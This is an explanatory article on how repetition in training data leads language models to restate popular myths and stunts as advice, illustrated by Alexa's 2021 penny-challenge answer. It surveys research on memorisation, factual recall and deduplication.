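# When popularity in training data is mistaken for endorsement in model outputs

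## How a common claim can become a recommendation

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by estimating, one small piece at a time, how a passage is likely to continue. Its developers train it on a corpus, a huge collection of documents in which some claims appear in thousands of passages and others in only one. Claim frequency is the number of training passages that state a claim, in any wording. It is some guide to truth because people repeat many true and useful things, but they also repeat superstitions, slogans, jokes and accounts of foolish stunts. A model makes a popularity error when it endorses a claim because the claim appears so often in its training text. To endorse is to present a claim as true or an action as advisable, rather than only report that people say it or do it.

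### The penny challenge

An incident in December 2021 shows how a report of an action can become a recommendation to do it. Kristin Livdahl's ten-year-old daughter had been doing exercises from a physical education teacher's YouTube videos, such as rolling over on the floor while holding a shoe on one foot. She then asked Alexa, the voice assistant in Amazon's Echo speakers, for another challenge. Citing the website ourcommunitynow.com, Alexa described pushing a phone charger partway into a wall outlet and touching a penny to the exposed prongs, which can cause violent shocks and fires. Livdahl posted the reply on Twitter on 26 December. According to Tom's Guide's *Alexa tells 10-year-old to touch penny to outlet*, she had been in the room and nobody tried the stunt.

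The website had not recommended the challenge either. 9to5Mac's *Amazon responds after Alexa encourages dangerous penny challenge* reports that the sentence came from an article titled "Watch Out, Parents—the Viral 'Outlet Challenge' Has Kids Doing the Unthinkable!" Right after the words that Alexa read out, its writer explained that the sparks were supposed to bring internet fame and added, "Obviously, do NOT attempt this!" In a statement carried by The Hill's *Amazon updates AI after Alexa tells 10-year-old to try ‘penny challenge’*, an Amazon spokesperson called the answer an error and said that the company had quickly fixed it, but did not explain what had gone wrong or what Amazon's engineers had changed. When 9to5Mac's writer later tried similar requests, Alexa offered a game based on Fortnite or a definition of "challenge".

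Amazon's scientists had, however, published accounts of how question-answering systems of that period worked. Amazon Science's *Establishing a new standard in answer selection precision* describes a system that runs a keyword search, splits the documents it finds into sentences, and estimates how likely each sentence, taken separately, is to be the right answer. The scientists were concerned that this approach missed answers. If an article opens by naming Serena Williams and continues "She was born on September 26, 1981", a system that scores the second sentence alone cannot identify "she". Their solution was to include the neighbouring sentences. Zhang, Vu and Moschitti (2022), in *In Situ Answer Sentence Selection at Web-scale*, also describe ranking single sentences from fetched text as the current approach. Amazon has not confirmed that such a system produced the penny answer, but the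 answer closely fits this design. On its own, a sentence that begins "The challenge is simple" strongly matches a request for a challenge, and the warnings were in the title and the next sentence.

Alexa's reply named its source and introduced the text as something from the web. But because the child had asked what to do, this description of a website's contents worked as a suggestion. The editor of Tom's Guide argued that the attribution did not absolve Amazon, and the incident record in OECD's *AI Chatbots' Empathy Gap Poses Risks to Children* (2024) simply describes Alexa as instructing a child to perform the stunt.

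### Four properties of a claim

Counting pages about the outlet stunt would not have helped Alexa, because warnings against the stunt also added to the amount of text about it. The stunt had been spreading among teenagers since at least January 2020, when Education Week (2020) passed on advice that schools should warn parents before something happened. A fire captain in Provo, Utah, also posted a warning on TikTok. Both had to describe the stunt to warn against it.

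It helps to separate four properties of a claim: whether people state it often, whether those who state it are asserting it, whether it is true, and whether acting on it is advisable for the person who asks. A claim can have any one of these properties and lack any of the others.

English speakers often write "pigs fly" but almost never mean it, an example given by Weidinger and colleagues in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021). Philosophers distinguish between using words to make a claim and merely mentioning them, and software handles this distinction poorly in more than one setting. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) documents automated filters that flag people who quote hateful remarks in order to rebut them, which is the reverse of Alexa's mistake.

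The claim that cracking one's knuckles leads to arthritis is common but false. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a test of popular misconceptions, includes it along with a reply from GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, that frequent cracking may cause the disease. A less obvious example is an experiment, cited by Weidinger and colleagues, in which GPT-3 often answered with a common entity such as "America" when the correct answer was a rare one, such as a town in Namibia.

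An action's popularity does not show that it is advisable. In the "blackout challenge", participants hold their breath until they faint. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *Dangerous Social Media Challenges* reports that at least 15 children under 12 had died attempting it by November 2022. A stunt can also be less common than the amount of material about it suggests. The paediatrician Bhaskar (2025) points out that social media algorithms make risky content seem more common than it is.

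A sincere claim can still be false or bad advice. A believer in astrology who writes that Libras have friendly personalities means it, but Lin and colleagues, who count only literal truth about the world, mark the statement false. Sincere bad advice is more dangerous. People pass on in good faith the tip that coughing can stop a heart attack, and someone with chest pain who coughs instead of calling an ambulance loses time.

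The last pair, truth and advisability, is the hardest to keep apart, because a statement can be accurate and still be terrible to act on. The sentence Alexa read out correctly described the outlet challenge. Advisability also depends on who is asking. Weidinger and colleagues imagine a user with a sudden headache, faintness, nausea and double vision, and a model that replies that the user is probably just hungover. Even if a hangover did explain most such complaints, the reply would be bad advice, because these are also symptoms of an aneurysm, and waiting with an aneurysm does far more harm than seeking care for a hangover.

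### From next-word prediction to an answer

Whether a model can respect these distinctions depends on what its training rewards. Developers begin by collecting text from across the internet, filtering out some harmful material and removing duplicates. They then pretrain the model, which is the first and largest stage of training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the numerical strengths of its internal connections, to make the token that actually follows more probable next time. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which continues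 text but has not yet been trained as an assistant.

All these adjustments are made to reduce a single score, which Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) write in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* as the average of −log p̂(x), where x is a passage drawn from the training text and p̂(x) is the probability the model gives it. The score is lowest when the model's probabilities equal those of the training text. It does not measure whether a passage is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a plain-language companion to the paper, notes that the statements in the corpus carry no "true/false" labels and that the model gets only examples of fluent language.

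Suppose that 100 training passages complete the same sentence about knuckle cracking, 80 saying that it causes arthritis and 20 saying that it doesn't. A model that gives the arthritis claim a probability of 0.8 and the correction 0.2 has an average loss of about 0.50, using natural logarithms. A model that gives the correction 0.99 and the arthritis claim 0.01 has an average loss of about 3.69, more than seven times as high. Pretraining therefore pushes a model towards the 80–20 split and away from the accurate answer. Real passages vary more than this, and a model can learn that the ending depends on the context, so that it continues a medical textbook differently from a chat among friends. But pretraining still rewards the model for predicting what each kind of writer would put next.

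Software turns a model's probabilities into an answer by sampling: it picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Because the choice is partly random, the same question can produce different answers. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for the first author's birthday, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Developers can also have the software take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. In the knuckle example, where the arthritis story has an 80 per cent majority in the corpus, random sampling would return that story about four times in five, while greedy decoding would return it every time.

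Before releasing a model to the public, developers put it through post-training, which turns the text predictor into an assistant. They train it further on example answers and use reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more probable. For mathematics and programming, the reward can come from an automatic check that the answer is correct. Most requests for advice have no such check, so the reward comes from judges who say which of several answers they prefer. Post-training weakens the influence of the original training text. Kalai and colleagues report that it reduces errors such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories, so a base model's behaviour is a poor guide to how the finished assistant will answer.

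Many assistants also use retrieval, which fetches web pages or other documents and places them in the text the model is continuing. A claim can then enter an answer through a retrieved page, but training can still influence the answer. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites work from 2023 on tasks where a model must judge whether a premise supports a conclusion. The models sometimes relied on whether the conclusion appeared in their pretraining data instead of on the premise.

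### Imitative falsehoods and their look-alikes

Lin and colleagues introduced the term "imitative falsehood" for a false answer that a model gives because its training text makes it likely. The pretraining objective encourages this kind of error. They contrast it with a slip in arithmetic. Asked for 1241 × 123, GPT-3 gave 14812, when the product is 152,643. It made this error because it had learned multiplication badly, not because many writers had published the wrong product. A closer fit to the training data should make such slips rarer but imitative falsehoods more common.

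The term covers only false answers, so it excludes a true description that a model presents as a suggestion, even though that can also be a popularity error if repetition causes it. The term also implies a cause, which a wrong answer alone does not prove. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a model may answer some of their questions wrongly because of unusual syntax or style.

Invented details have nearly the opposite cause: the facts are too rare in the training data. For arbitrary facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on a base model's error rate. Leaving aside small correction terms, the rate is at least the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training data. If 20 per cent of birthdays occur once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Large models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, because many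 documents repeat it. The proof assumes training data without mistakes, so it does not cover popular falsehoods, which the paper classes as "garbage in, garbage out" and does not treat formally. Because models are generally reliable on well-known facts, their rare mistakes about them may be more harmful. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that a model that is right 99 per cent of the time could be a greater hazard than one that is right half the time, because people come to rely on it.

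A model that repeats one bad source is not making a popularity error, as when Google's search assistant recommended glue for pizza because of a single joke post. A falsehood planted in training data or on a web page to mislead a model is a security problem. The distinction is less clear when the planting happens on a large scale. In 2017, automated submissions flooded a US government consultation on net neutrality and made certain views look more widespread than they were. A model trained on such text would respond to how often the views appeared, regardless of who had submitted them. Still, the defence against an attacker is to find and exclude the attacker's text, which would not prevent every popularity error, because these errors can arise even when everyone who contributed to the corpus wrote in good faith.

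By this standard, the penny challenge was not a popularity error. Alexa took one sentence from one fetched page and lost the warning around it, and nothing in the public accounts suggests that repetition in training data played a part. The Alexa of 2021 was also a different kind of product from today's assistants. *All the lives of Alexa* (Signorelli, 2025) describes Amazon's later move to generative AI with Alexa Plus. But a model can also lose a warning during training, and there repetition does matter. Every article that explains the outlet stunt to alert parents gives a model another passage in which the instructions follow the word "challenge".

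## How repetition becomes memorised wording and recalled facts

A model can often recite a sentence that occurs hundreds of times in its training corpus. Reciting a training passage word for word, or nearly so, is called memorisation. If a claim occurs in hundreds of differently worded sentences, the model can often answer a question about it in new words. Answering from training without looking anything up is called factual recall. Repetition strengthens both, though not at the same rate or under the same conditions, and both can lead a model to reproduce popular falsehoods. It can recite a slogan because the exact words were repeated, or restate a myth because many writers have stated it in one form or another.

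### Measuring memorised wording

To test for memorisation, researchers give a model the beginning of a passage from its training data and check whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string s as extractable with k tokens of context if the training data contain a k-token string p followed directly by s, and the model outputs s when prompted with p under greedy decoding. For example, if the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789" and the model responds to "My phone number is" with "555-6789", the number is extractable. The experiments required an exact match over 50 tokens, or about 25 words, which is longer than a typical English sentence.

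They applied the test to GPT-Neo, a family of four openly released models with between 125 million and 6 billion parameters. Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a model, mostly its weights, and their count is the usual measure of a model's size. All four models were trained on the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of books, web pages and code, so the team could count how often each passage occurred there. A random sample would have contained hardly any heavily repeated passages, so for each of ten sequence lengths, the team drew 1,000 sequences from each narrow range of repetition counts, up to about 900 copies.

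The models completed a larger share of the passages as the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt increased. All three relationships were roughly log-linear, so multiplying any of these quantities by a fixed factor added a roughly fixed number of percentage points. The models rarely completed passages that occurred only a few times, but completed those with hundreds of copies far more often. A tenfold increase in model size added 19 percentage points. The 6-billion-parameter model completed 33 per cent of the passages after a prompt of 50 tokens and 65 per cent after 450. The sample was chosen to contain a lot of repeated text, so these percentages do not apply to the whole corpus, the Pile. Carlini and colleagues estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1 per cent of it.

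A model can correctly continue some text that it has never seen. To check how much this mattered, the team gave the same prompts to GPT-2, a similar model family trained on different web pages. It completed about 6 per cent of them, against 40 per cent for the GPT-Neo model of similar size, and most of its correct completions were number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that a model that recites the numbers from 1 to 1,000 may simply have learned to count. They propose comparing the model's loss on a string with the lowest loss that a second model reaches after training on everything except that string. Only the amount by which the first model's loss is lower counts as memorisation.

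The choice of measure can reverse the order in which a model appears to memorise strings. Ghosh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked three that appeared at different frequencies. By the usual recitation measure, the model memorised the most frequent string first, after 6 passes through the data, and the rarest last, after 12. The stricter measure gave the opposite order. The frequent string shared more of its structure with other strings, so a model could predict it fairly well without having seen it. Recitation tests therefore overstate how much common text a model has learned by heart. This matters less for popularity errors than for privacy or copyright, because a cliché can end up in an answer whether the model stored it whole or pieced it together from similar sentences, and how the model produced it has no bearing on whether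 it is true.

*Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (Borkar, Mireshghallah and Smith, 2026) found that larger models still memorise more. It applied the same 50-token test to fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing model further on a smaller dataset. Across models from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, the share of memorised passages grew as a power of model size, with an exponent between 0.39 and 0.83, so a model ten times larger would memorise about two and a half to seven times as much. The larger models mostly added to what the smaller ones had memorised, and the 14-billion-parameter model memorised 93 to 95 per cent of the passages that the smallest model had.

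Borkar and colleagues also compared memorised passages with others that were equally easy for the base model to learn. They counted how often the eight-token fragments of each passage appeared elsewhere in the fine-tuning data. Among mathematical web pages that the model learned quickly, the median total was 4,700 for the memorised passages and 35 for the rest. A passage can evidently become more likely to be memorised even when only pieces of it are repeated.

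### Near-copies

Popular sayings and stories seldom circulate in one fixed form, so it matters whether altered copies reinforce each other. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024) tested this in *Mosaic Memory* with artificial sequences of 100 tokens. They placed ten copies of each sequence at random points in a public-domain book, fine-tuned a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 100 such books, and measured how well the model's loss separated sequences in the fine-tuning data from sequences outside it. Their score is the chance that this test ranks an included sequence as more likely to have been in the data than an excluded one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

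Ten exact copies gave a score of 0.90. When the researchers changed 4 tokens in each of the other copies, the score for the original sequence fell only to 0.87. With 32 tokens changed, nearly a third of the sequence, it was 0.68, still above the 0.59 for a single copy. The model had combined overlapping fragments from different versions, which is the "mosaic" of the title. Imperial College London's *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards* (2026), which covers the group's later journal article, reports that copies with 10 per cent of their text altered keep 60 to 80 per cent of the effect of exact copies.

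Counting only exact copies underestimates how often a text is repeated, because training data also contains near-copies. In the Pile, Shilov and colleagues found that almost 30 per cent of duplicated sequences also had at least one near-copy with no more than 4 tokens changed, and that 10 per cent had as many near-copies as exact copies. The log-linear trend that Carlini's team found between memorisation and the number of exact copies therefore reflects some repetition that the team didn't count. Software that removes only exact duplicates also leaves near-copies in the data, so it removes only some of the repetition.

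### When a familiar phrase overrides an instruction

A model can repeat memorised wording even when the user has explicitly asked for something else. In the memo trap task, which Alisa Liu and Jiacheng Liu devised, a model has to write a quotation that begins with "Absence" and ends with "heavy". The proverb is "Absence makes the heart grow fonder", so the model must replace the familiar last word to follow the instruction.

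*Inverse Scaling* (2023), a study of tasks on which larger models do worse, reports that accuracy on this task fell steadily with size in most of the model families it covered. GPT-4 scored below chance both with and without reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the version without it did worse than every GPT-3 model. Larger models memorise more, which could explain this. The proverb's last word follows its opening in many training passages, and a larger model fits those passages more closely, so it gives the usual ending a higher probability. The instruction appears only once, in the prompt, and has to outweigh all of those passages. The prompt also contains the proverb's opening, and in the extraction tests, models produce memorised text when given the beginning of a passage.

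A known weakness of the task is that a test of only the next word would fail a model that could be producing a longer quotation, one that includes "fonder" and reaches "heavy" later. The scores are also from 2023, and developers have since put far more effort into training models to follow instructions. The scores are therefore good evidence that the mechanism exists, but poor evidence of how often a current assistant would make this mistake.

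A misquoted proverb does no harm, but some sayings give advice. "Feed a cold, starve a fever" also has a fixed ending, and a model that has begun to quote it is likely to finish it that way, whether or not a feverish patient should eat.

### Reciting a fact and being able to use it

A model that can recite a passage may not be able to answer questions about its facts. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) studied this difference using invented material, so that the models could not rely on earlier training for the answers. They used GPT-4o to invent events, write a structured fact sheet for each, and turn each sheet into documents in five styles, including news articles, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. They then fine-tuned several base models on a mixture of 5 per cent fiction and 95 per cent ordinary web text, and tested them with multiple-choice questions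 that GPT-4o could not answer without the documents.

The fact sheets were the worst teaching material, even though they listed every fact plainly. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on them memorised most of their wording but improved less on the questions than it did after training on the varied documents, where the facts were scattered through running prose.

Two features of the experiment weaken this result. There were far fewer fact sheets than documents, so the model saw each sheet more often, and the team did not separate the effect of this rapid repetition from that of variety. Scores also rose, though slightly less, on questions about events that the team had kept out of training, so part of the improvement must have come from learning the general style of the invented world. Still, Kirchenbauer and colleagues note that the result agrees with earlier findings that varied wording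 helps models acquire knowledge. It suggests that a model trained on a chain letter copied ten thousand times without change would mostly learn to recite the letter, whereas a myth that ten thousand people retell in their own words could well become something the model can state when asked.

### Counting the documents behind an answer

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, compared models' factual recall with the contents of training corpora. For each trivia question, they identified the main entity in the question and the entity that answered it, such as Dante and Florence for a question about where Dante was born. They then used software to search the corpora for documents that mentioned both, which they called relevant documents.

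Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, a multilingual model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25 per cent of questions correctly when its corpus held around 10 relevant documents, and more than 55 per cent when it held around 10,000. To check whether questions about obscure things are simply harder, Kandpal and colleagues used a second set of questions, which people had answered with the necessary background text in front of them. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern.

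To test whether the documents themselves made the difference, the team trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters, then chose 100 trivia questions from each band of document counts and deleted every relevant document, about 30 per cent of the corpus. They then trained the same kind of model on what was left. The new model did much worse than the old one on questions that had started with many relevant documents, but about the same on questions that had started with few, which neither model could answer. The second model had also trained for 30 per cent fewer steps and was slightly weaker overall, but general weakness alone would not explain why the losses grew with the number of deleted documents.

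Kandpal and colleagues ranked the trivia questions by how many relevant documents each had in five large collections of web text, which different groups had assembled by different methods. The rankings were nearly the same, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.97. Two models from different developers were therefore probably trained most often on the same claims, so their agreement on a popular claim is weak evidence that it is true.

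### Where entity counts go wrong

A document that mentions Dante and Florence need not state that Dante was born there. When Kandpal's team read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions, only 33 per cent contained enough information to answer the question. Another 27 per cent contained something useful, and 40 per cent did not help at all. Counting documents that mentioned only one of a question's two entities worked less well. Among questions whose entities appeared together fewer than five times, that count had no correlation with accuracy.

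Entity counts are an even less reliable measure of how often a corpus makes a claim when the claim is contested. A page that blames arthritis on knuckle cracking and a page that refutes the idea both mention knuckles and arthritis, so an entity count would add the refutation to the myth's total. Claim frequency is much harder to obtain from a corpus, and studies that use entity counts instead can overestimate it by a wide margin.

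Researchers can avoid the problem by inventing facts and inserting them into the training text a known number of times. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed short biographies of 20,000 imaginary people into a billion tokens of educational web text. Each biography gave details such as a birth date, a university and an employer, and each person appeared between 1 and 256 times. Their model, tiny by current standards at about 42 million parameters, rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer. Recall rose from 20 to 80 per cent between roughly 10 and 100 exposures.

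Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, used models with 360 million parameters and facts such as "Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles". Another model paraphrased each fact in 200 to 300 short documents per language, imitating the way real facts appear in advertisements, forum replies and news items. Accuracy on four-option questions rose quickly over the first 300 or so exposures and levelled off near 1,000, by which point accuracy in English had risen from 34 to 96 per cent.

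The curve for BLOOM is much flatter, even though BLOOM is hundreds of times larger. With thousands of relevant documents, it answered little more than half the questions correctly. Gaber and colleagues suggest that counting entities may explain the difference, because many documents mention the entity but leave out the fact. This is probably only part of the explanation. If a third of the relevant documents state the fact, 10,000 documents still provide over 3,000 exposures, well past the point where the small models levelled off. The overcounting could be far worse for some questions than for others. The tests also differ, since BLOOM had to produce the answer itself and Gaber's models only had to pick it from four options.

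These thresholds also depend on how developers train a model. Lu and Zhang mainly studied 4-bit arithmetic, which reduces the computation needed for training. In runs on biographies alone, the 4-bit model needed 32 per cent more exposures than the ordinary one to reach the same recall, yet its loss on fresh text of the same kind was only about half a per cent higher. Loss is an average over all the text, so common facts dominate it. In this experiment, the people who appeared 256 times made up one ninth of the population but half of all the biographies. A developer who watched only the loss would hardly notice that the model had become slower to learn rare facts, including many corrections of popular myths.

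Exposure to a fact in one language does little to help a model answer questions about it in another. In Gaber's English–Arabic models, it had on average 0.9 per cent of the effect of exposure in the language of the question, and 5.9 per cent at 7 billion parameters. A myth that circulates only in Arabic should therefore have little effect on answers in English, at least in models of this size. Kazdan, Levi and colleagues (2026) report in *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* that as models become more capable, documents with the same meaning, such as translations, act increasingly like exact duplicates in training. Although they studied redundancy in training data and did not test whether models can answer questions across languages, both results suggest that larger models combine more of what they learn from separate documents. In the largest models, different wordings of a claim, and perhaps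 its translations, may therefore reinforce each other more than they do in these small experiments.

### A curve for recall

*Predictable Confabulations* (2026), by Smith, Shock and colleagues, is the most direct attempt to combine the effects of frequency and size. The team asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from climate change, which has about 1.2 million publications, to the prevention of school dropout in rural areas, which has 32. Software checked every reference against bibliographic databases and scored it for accuracy and relevance on a scale from 0 to 1. In a check by human reviewers, the software never accepted an invented reference as real.

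For the main analysis the team used 16 models, with between 1 and 405 billion parameters, that use all their parameters for every token. They fitted this curve to the scores:

quality = σ(1.48 log₁₀ P + 0.46 log₁₀ S − 5.19)

P is the number of parameters in billions, S is the number of publications on the topic, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Dividing 0.46 by 1.48 shows that a tenfold increase in publications on a topic raises recall about as much as doubling the size of the model.

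Smith and colleagues suggest interference as an explanation. A network has to store far more facts than it has independent directions to represent them, so the representations overlap and retrieving one fact picks up noise from others. Frequent facts leave a stronger signal, and larger networks have more room, so they have less noise. A model recalls a fact when its signal rises above the noise. The team presents this as a motivation for the curve, not a derivation, and other mechanisms could produce the same shape.

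Suppose that a million publications repeat a myth and a thousand state its correction, and that the curve holds for claims as it does for references. For a model with 70 billion parameters, log₁₀ P is 1.85. The myth's total is 1.48 × 1.85 + 0.46 × 6 − 5.19, or about 0.30, which the logistic function turns into a score of 0.57. For the correction, the 6 becomes a 3, the total falls to about −1.08 and the score to 0.25. The same calculation for other sizes gives these scores:

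| Parameters | Common myth | Rare correction |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| 70 billion | 0.57 | 0.25 |
| 405 billion | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 1.6 trillion (beyond the fitted range) | 0.91 | 0.72 |

Between the last two rows, the correction gains 0.21 and the myth only 0.10, because the myth is already near the top of the curve while the correction is still in the steep middle part. In this range, increasing model size helps the rare correction more than the common myth. Between 8 and 70 billion parameters, however, the myth gains 0.32 and the correction less than 0.2, so the gap between them widens. On this curve, the correction starts to gain faster than the myth once their scores add up to more than 1, at about 130 billion parameters in this example. A moderately larger model can therefore score higher on both and still have gained more on the myth than on the correction.

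The references themselves show the same extension into rarer material. Among papers that the models recalled correctly, the median number of citations was 2,419 for the Llama model with 8 billion parameters and 806 for the one with 405 billion. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the largest model in the study at 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural school dropout, so even at that size rarity had not stopped mattering. Smith and colleagues estimate that a score of 0.90 on the rarer topic would take roughly 50 trillion parameters. (The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, a reminder of how sensitive such projections are.)

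The values in the table are only a guide to the shape of the effect. Model size explains 42 per cent of the variation in scores and topic frequency another 18, so the curve accounts for 60 per cent in total. Scores for models of equal size differed by as much as 0.23, more than some of the gaps between the myth and its correction. The study is correlational, and the team used publication counts as a stand-in for training data, which they could not inspect. They tested only scholarly references, and folk beliefs may follow a different curve. The calculation also treats the myth and the correction as answers to two separate questions, but in practice they are often rival answers to the same one.

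A model that can't recall something seldom declines to answer. The smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, produced nine references on political science, and eight were the same famous book, Robert Dahl's *Polyarchy*, with different years of publication. Another small model, Qwen3 8B, used only 62 first-author surnames across 236 references, and used "Smith" in all 24 topics. Smith and colleagues interpret these as common items from the training data that the models produce when they lack a specific memory. If the same thing happens with other kinds of question, a model that has never properly learned a correction will tend to answer with whatever usually appears in that context in its training data.

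## What removing duplicates changes and what it leaves

Before training a model, developers use deduplication software to find repeated or nearly repeated text in the corpus and delete the surplus copies. Because repetition strengthens both recitation and recall, this should also weaken popular falsehoods, but only where they spread by copying. The software compares wording, so if ten thousand people each repeat a myth in their own words, it doesn't recognize their texts as duplicates.

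Plenty of text spreads by copying. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one garbled 61-word passage about wedding design 61,036 times in C4. C4 is a widely used collection of web pages, and its creators had already removed some duplicates.

### Exact copies

Lee and colleagues wrote software that finds any passage of at least 50 tokens that occurs word for word in more than one document. Comparing every pair of documents would take far too long, so the software joins the whole corpus into one string and sorts all its suffixes. A suffix is the text from some position to the end. The suffixes of "banana", in alphabetical order, are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Sorting puts suffixes that begin alike next to each other, so "ana" next to "anana" shows that "ana" occurs twice. Two copies of a paragraph end up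 side by side in the same way, and the software finds them by comparing each entry with the next in a single pass through the list. It then deletes the passage from one of the two documents and leaves the rest of that document in place.

People rarely express an idea in identical words unless one of them copied the other or both quoted the same source, so a long exact match is good evidence of copying. The method therefore leaves independent statements of the same idea in place. It flagged 7 per cent of the tokens in C4 and 19 per cent in RealNews, a collection of news articles, where many sites run the same report.

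### Near-copies

Exact matching of whole documents misses copies with small differences, such as a news agency report that opens with "MINEOLA, N.Y." on one site and "(AP)" on another. Developers commonly find these copies with MinHash, which estimates how much two documents overlap.

The software first lists every sequence of five consecutive words in each document. The similarity of two documents, s, is the number of sequences they share divided by the number of distinct sequences across both. "Cracking your knuckles will give you arthritis" contains three sequences. Adding "later" at the end creates a fourth, so the two versions share three sequences out of four and s is 0.75. "People who crack their knuckles get arthritis" makes the same claim but shares no five-word sequence with either version, so s is 0.

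Next, the software gives each document a signature, which is a list of numbers. A hash function turns each five-word sequence into a number that looks random but is always the same for that sequence. The software keeps the smallest number from each document and repeats the process with many hash functions to build the signature. For any one function, the chance that two documents have the same smallest number equals s. The share of matching numbers in two signatures therefore estimates the documents' similarity, as *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) explains.

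Even signatures are too numerous to compare in pairs. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, split each signature of 112 numbers into 14 buckets of 8, and they kept this setting for *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text in more than 1,000 languages. Two documents count as duplicates if all 8 numbers agree in at least one bucket. The chance of agreement in a given bucket is s⁸, and the chance of no agreement in any of the 14 is (1 − s⁸)¹⁴, so

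P(match) = 1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have about a 92 per cent chance of being matched. The chance falls to 77 per cent at 0.75 and 5 per cent at 0.5. Longer signatures make the cut-off sharper. With the 450 buckets of 20 hashes that Lee's team used, the chance is over 99 per cent at 0.8 and 0.04 per cent at 0.5. But no setting would catch independently worded statements of a claim, because their similarity is close to zero.

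Fairly light editing is enough to escape detection. If someone copies a 500-word article and changes every tenth word, half of the five-word sequences survive, the similarity s falls to about one third, and the FineWeb2 setting has about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the match. The *Mosaic Memory* experiments showed that such copies still add to memorisation.

Finally, the software groups matching documents into clusters. If document A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one cluster, even if A and C do not match. The FineWeb procedure keeps one randomly chosen document from each cluster.

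Keeping only one copy from each cluster can throw away a correction. Suppose that 4,000 sites carry a false 500-word article and that 100 of them have added a 50-word note explaining the error. The versions with and without the note have a similarity of about 0.91, so the software will almost certainly put them in one cluster. If it keeps a copy at random, the chance that the copy has the note is 2.5 per cent. Lee and colleagues point to a similar risk with exact matching. Attributions often repeat across documents, so the software could delete the attribution and leave the content, and a model would then learn the content without its source.

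### Effects on recitation and recall

Lee and colleagues measured the effect on memorised wording by training models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4 before and after deduplication, then having each generate 100,000 passages without a prompt. After one pass through the original data, 1.9 per cent of the tokens a model generated belonged to runs of at least 50 tokens copied from the corpus. The figure fell to 0.19 per cent when duplicates were removed with MinHash, and to 0.14 per cent when they were removed by exact matching. The models trained on deduplicated data predicted new text about as well as the model trained on the original data, and in some tests better.

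Removing duplicates did not eliminate recitation. Given the first 32 tokens of a passage with duplicates in the corpus, the original model closely matched the true continuation more than 40 per cent of the time. The models trained on deduplicated data did so less often, but they still copied these passages more than passages that had always been unique, which suggests that both methods missed some of the repetition.

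These models are old and small, but later developers had the same reasons to deduplicate, and the result fits what experiments on repetition have found since. The result concerns wording, though, and the team did not test whether deduplication changed which claims the models state as fact. If varied wording teaches facts better than exact copies do, as the experiment with invented events suggested, deduplication removes the repetition that leads models to reproduce slogans but leaves most of the repetition that leads them to recall claims as "facts".

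### Copies that developers leave in

Some developers deduplicate more thoroughly than others. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an openly documented family of models, reports removing about two thirds of the web documents as exact copies and then about a quarter of the rest with MinHash, before a final search for repeated passages.

To build FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues first removed duplicates across all 96 snapshots then available from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a new snapshot of the web every few months. The oldest snapshots lost up to 90 per cent of their text. To the team's surprise, a model trained on the result was hardly better than one trained on the text with all its duplicates. They then took a snapshot from 2013 and trained one model on the tenth that had survived and another on the text they had removed, after deduplicating that text separately. The removed text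 produced the better model. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages, because good pages tend to stay online and so turn up again in later snapshots.

The team therefore deduplicated each snapshot separately, which left 20 trillion tokens instead of 4 trillion. A page that stays online can now appear in the corpus once for every snapshot that includes it, which gives old claims an advantage over new ones. If each page stating a myth appears in 60 snapshots and each page correcting it appears in 10, a myth page counts six times as much as a correction.

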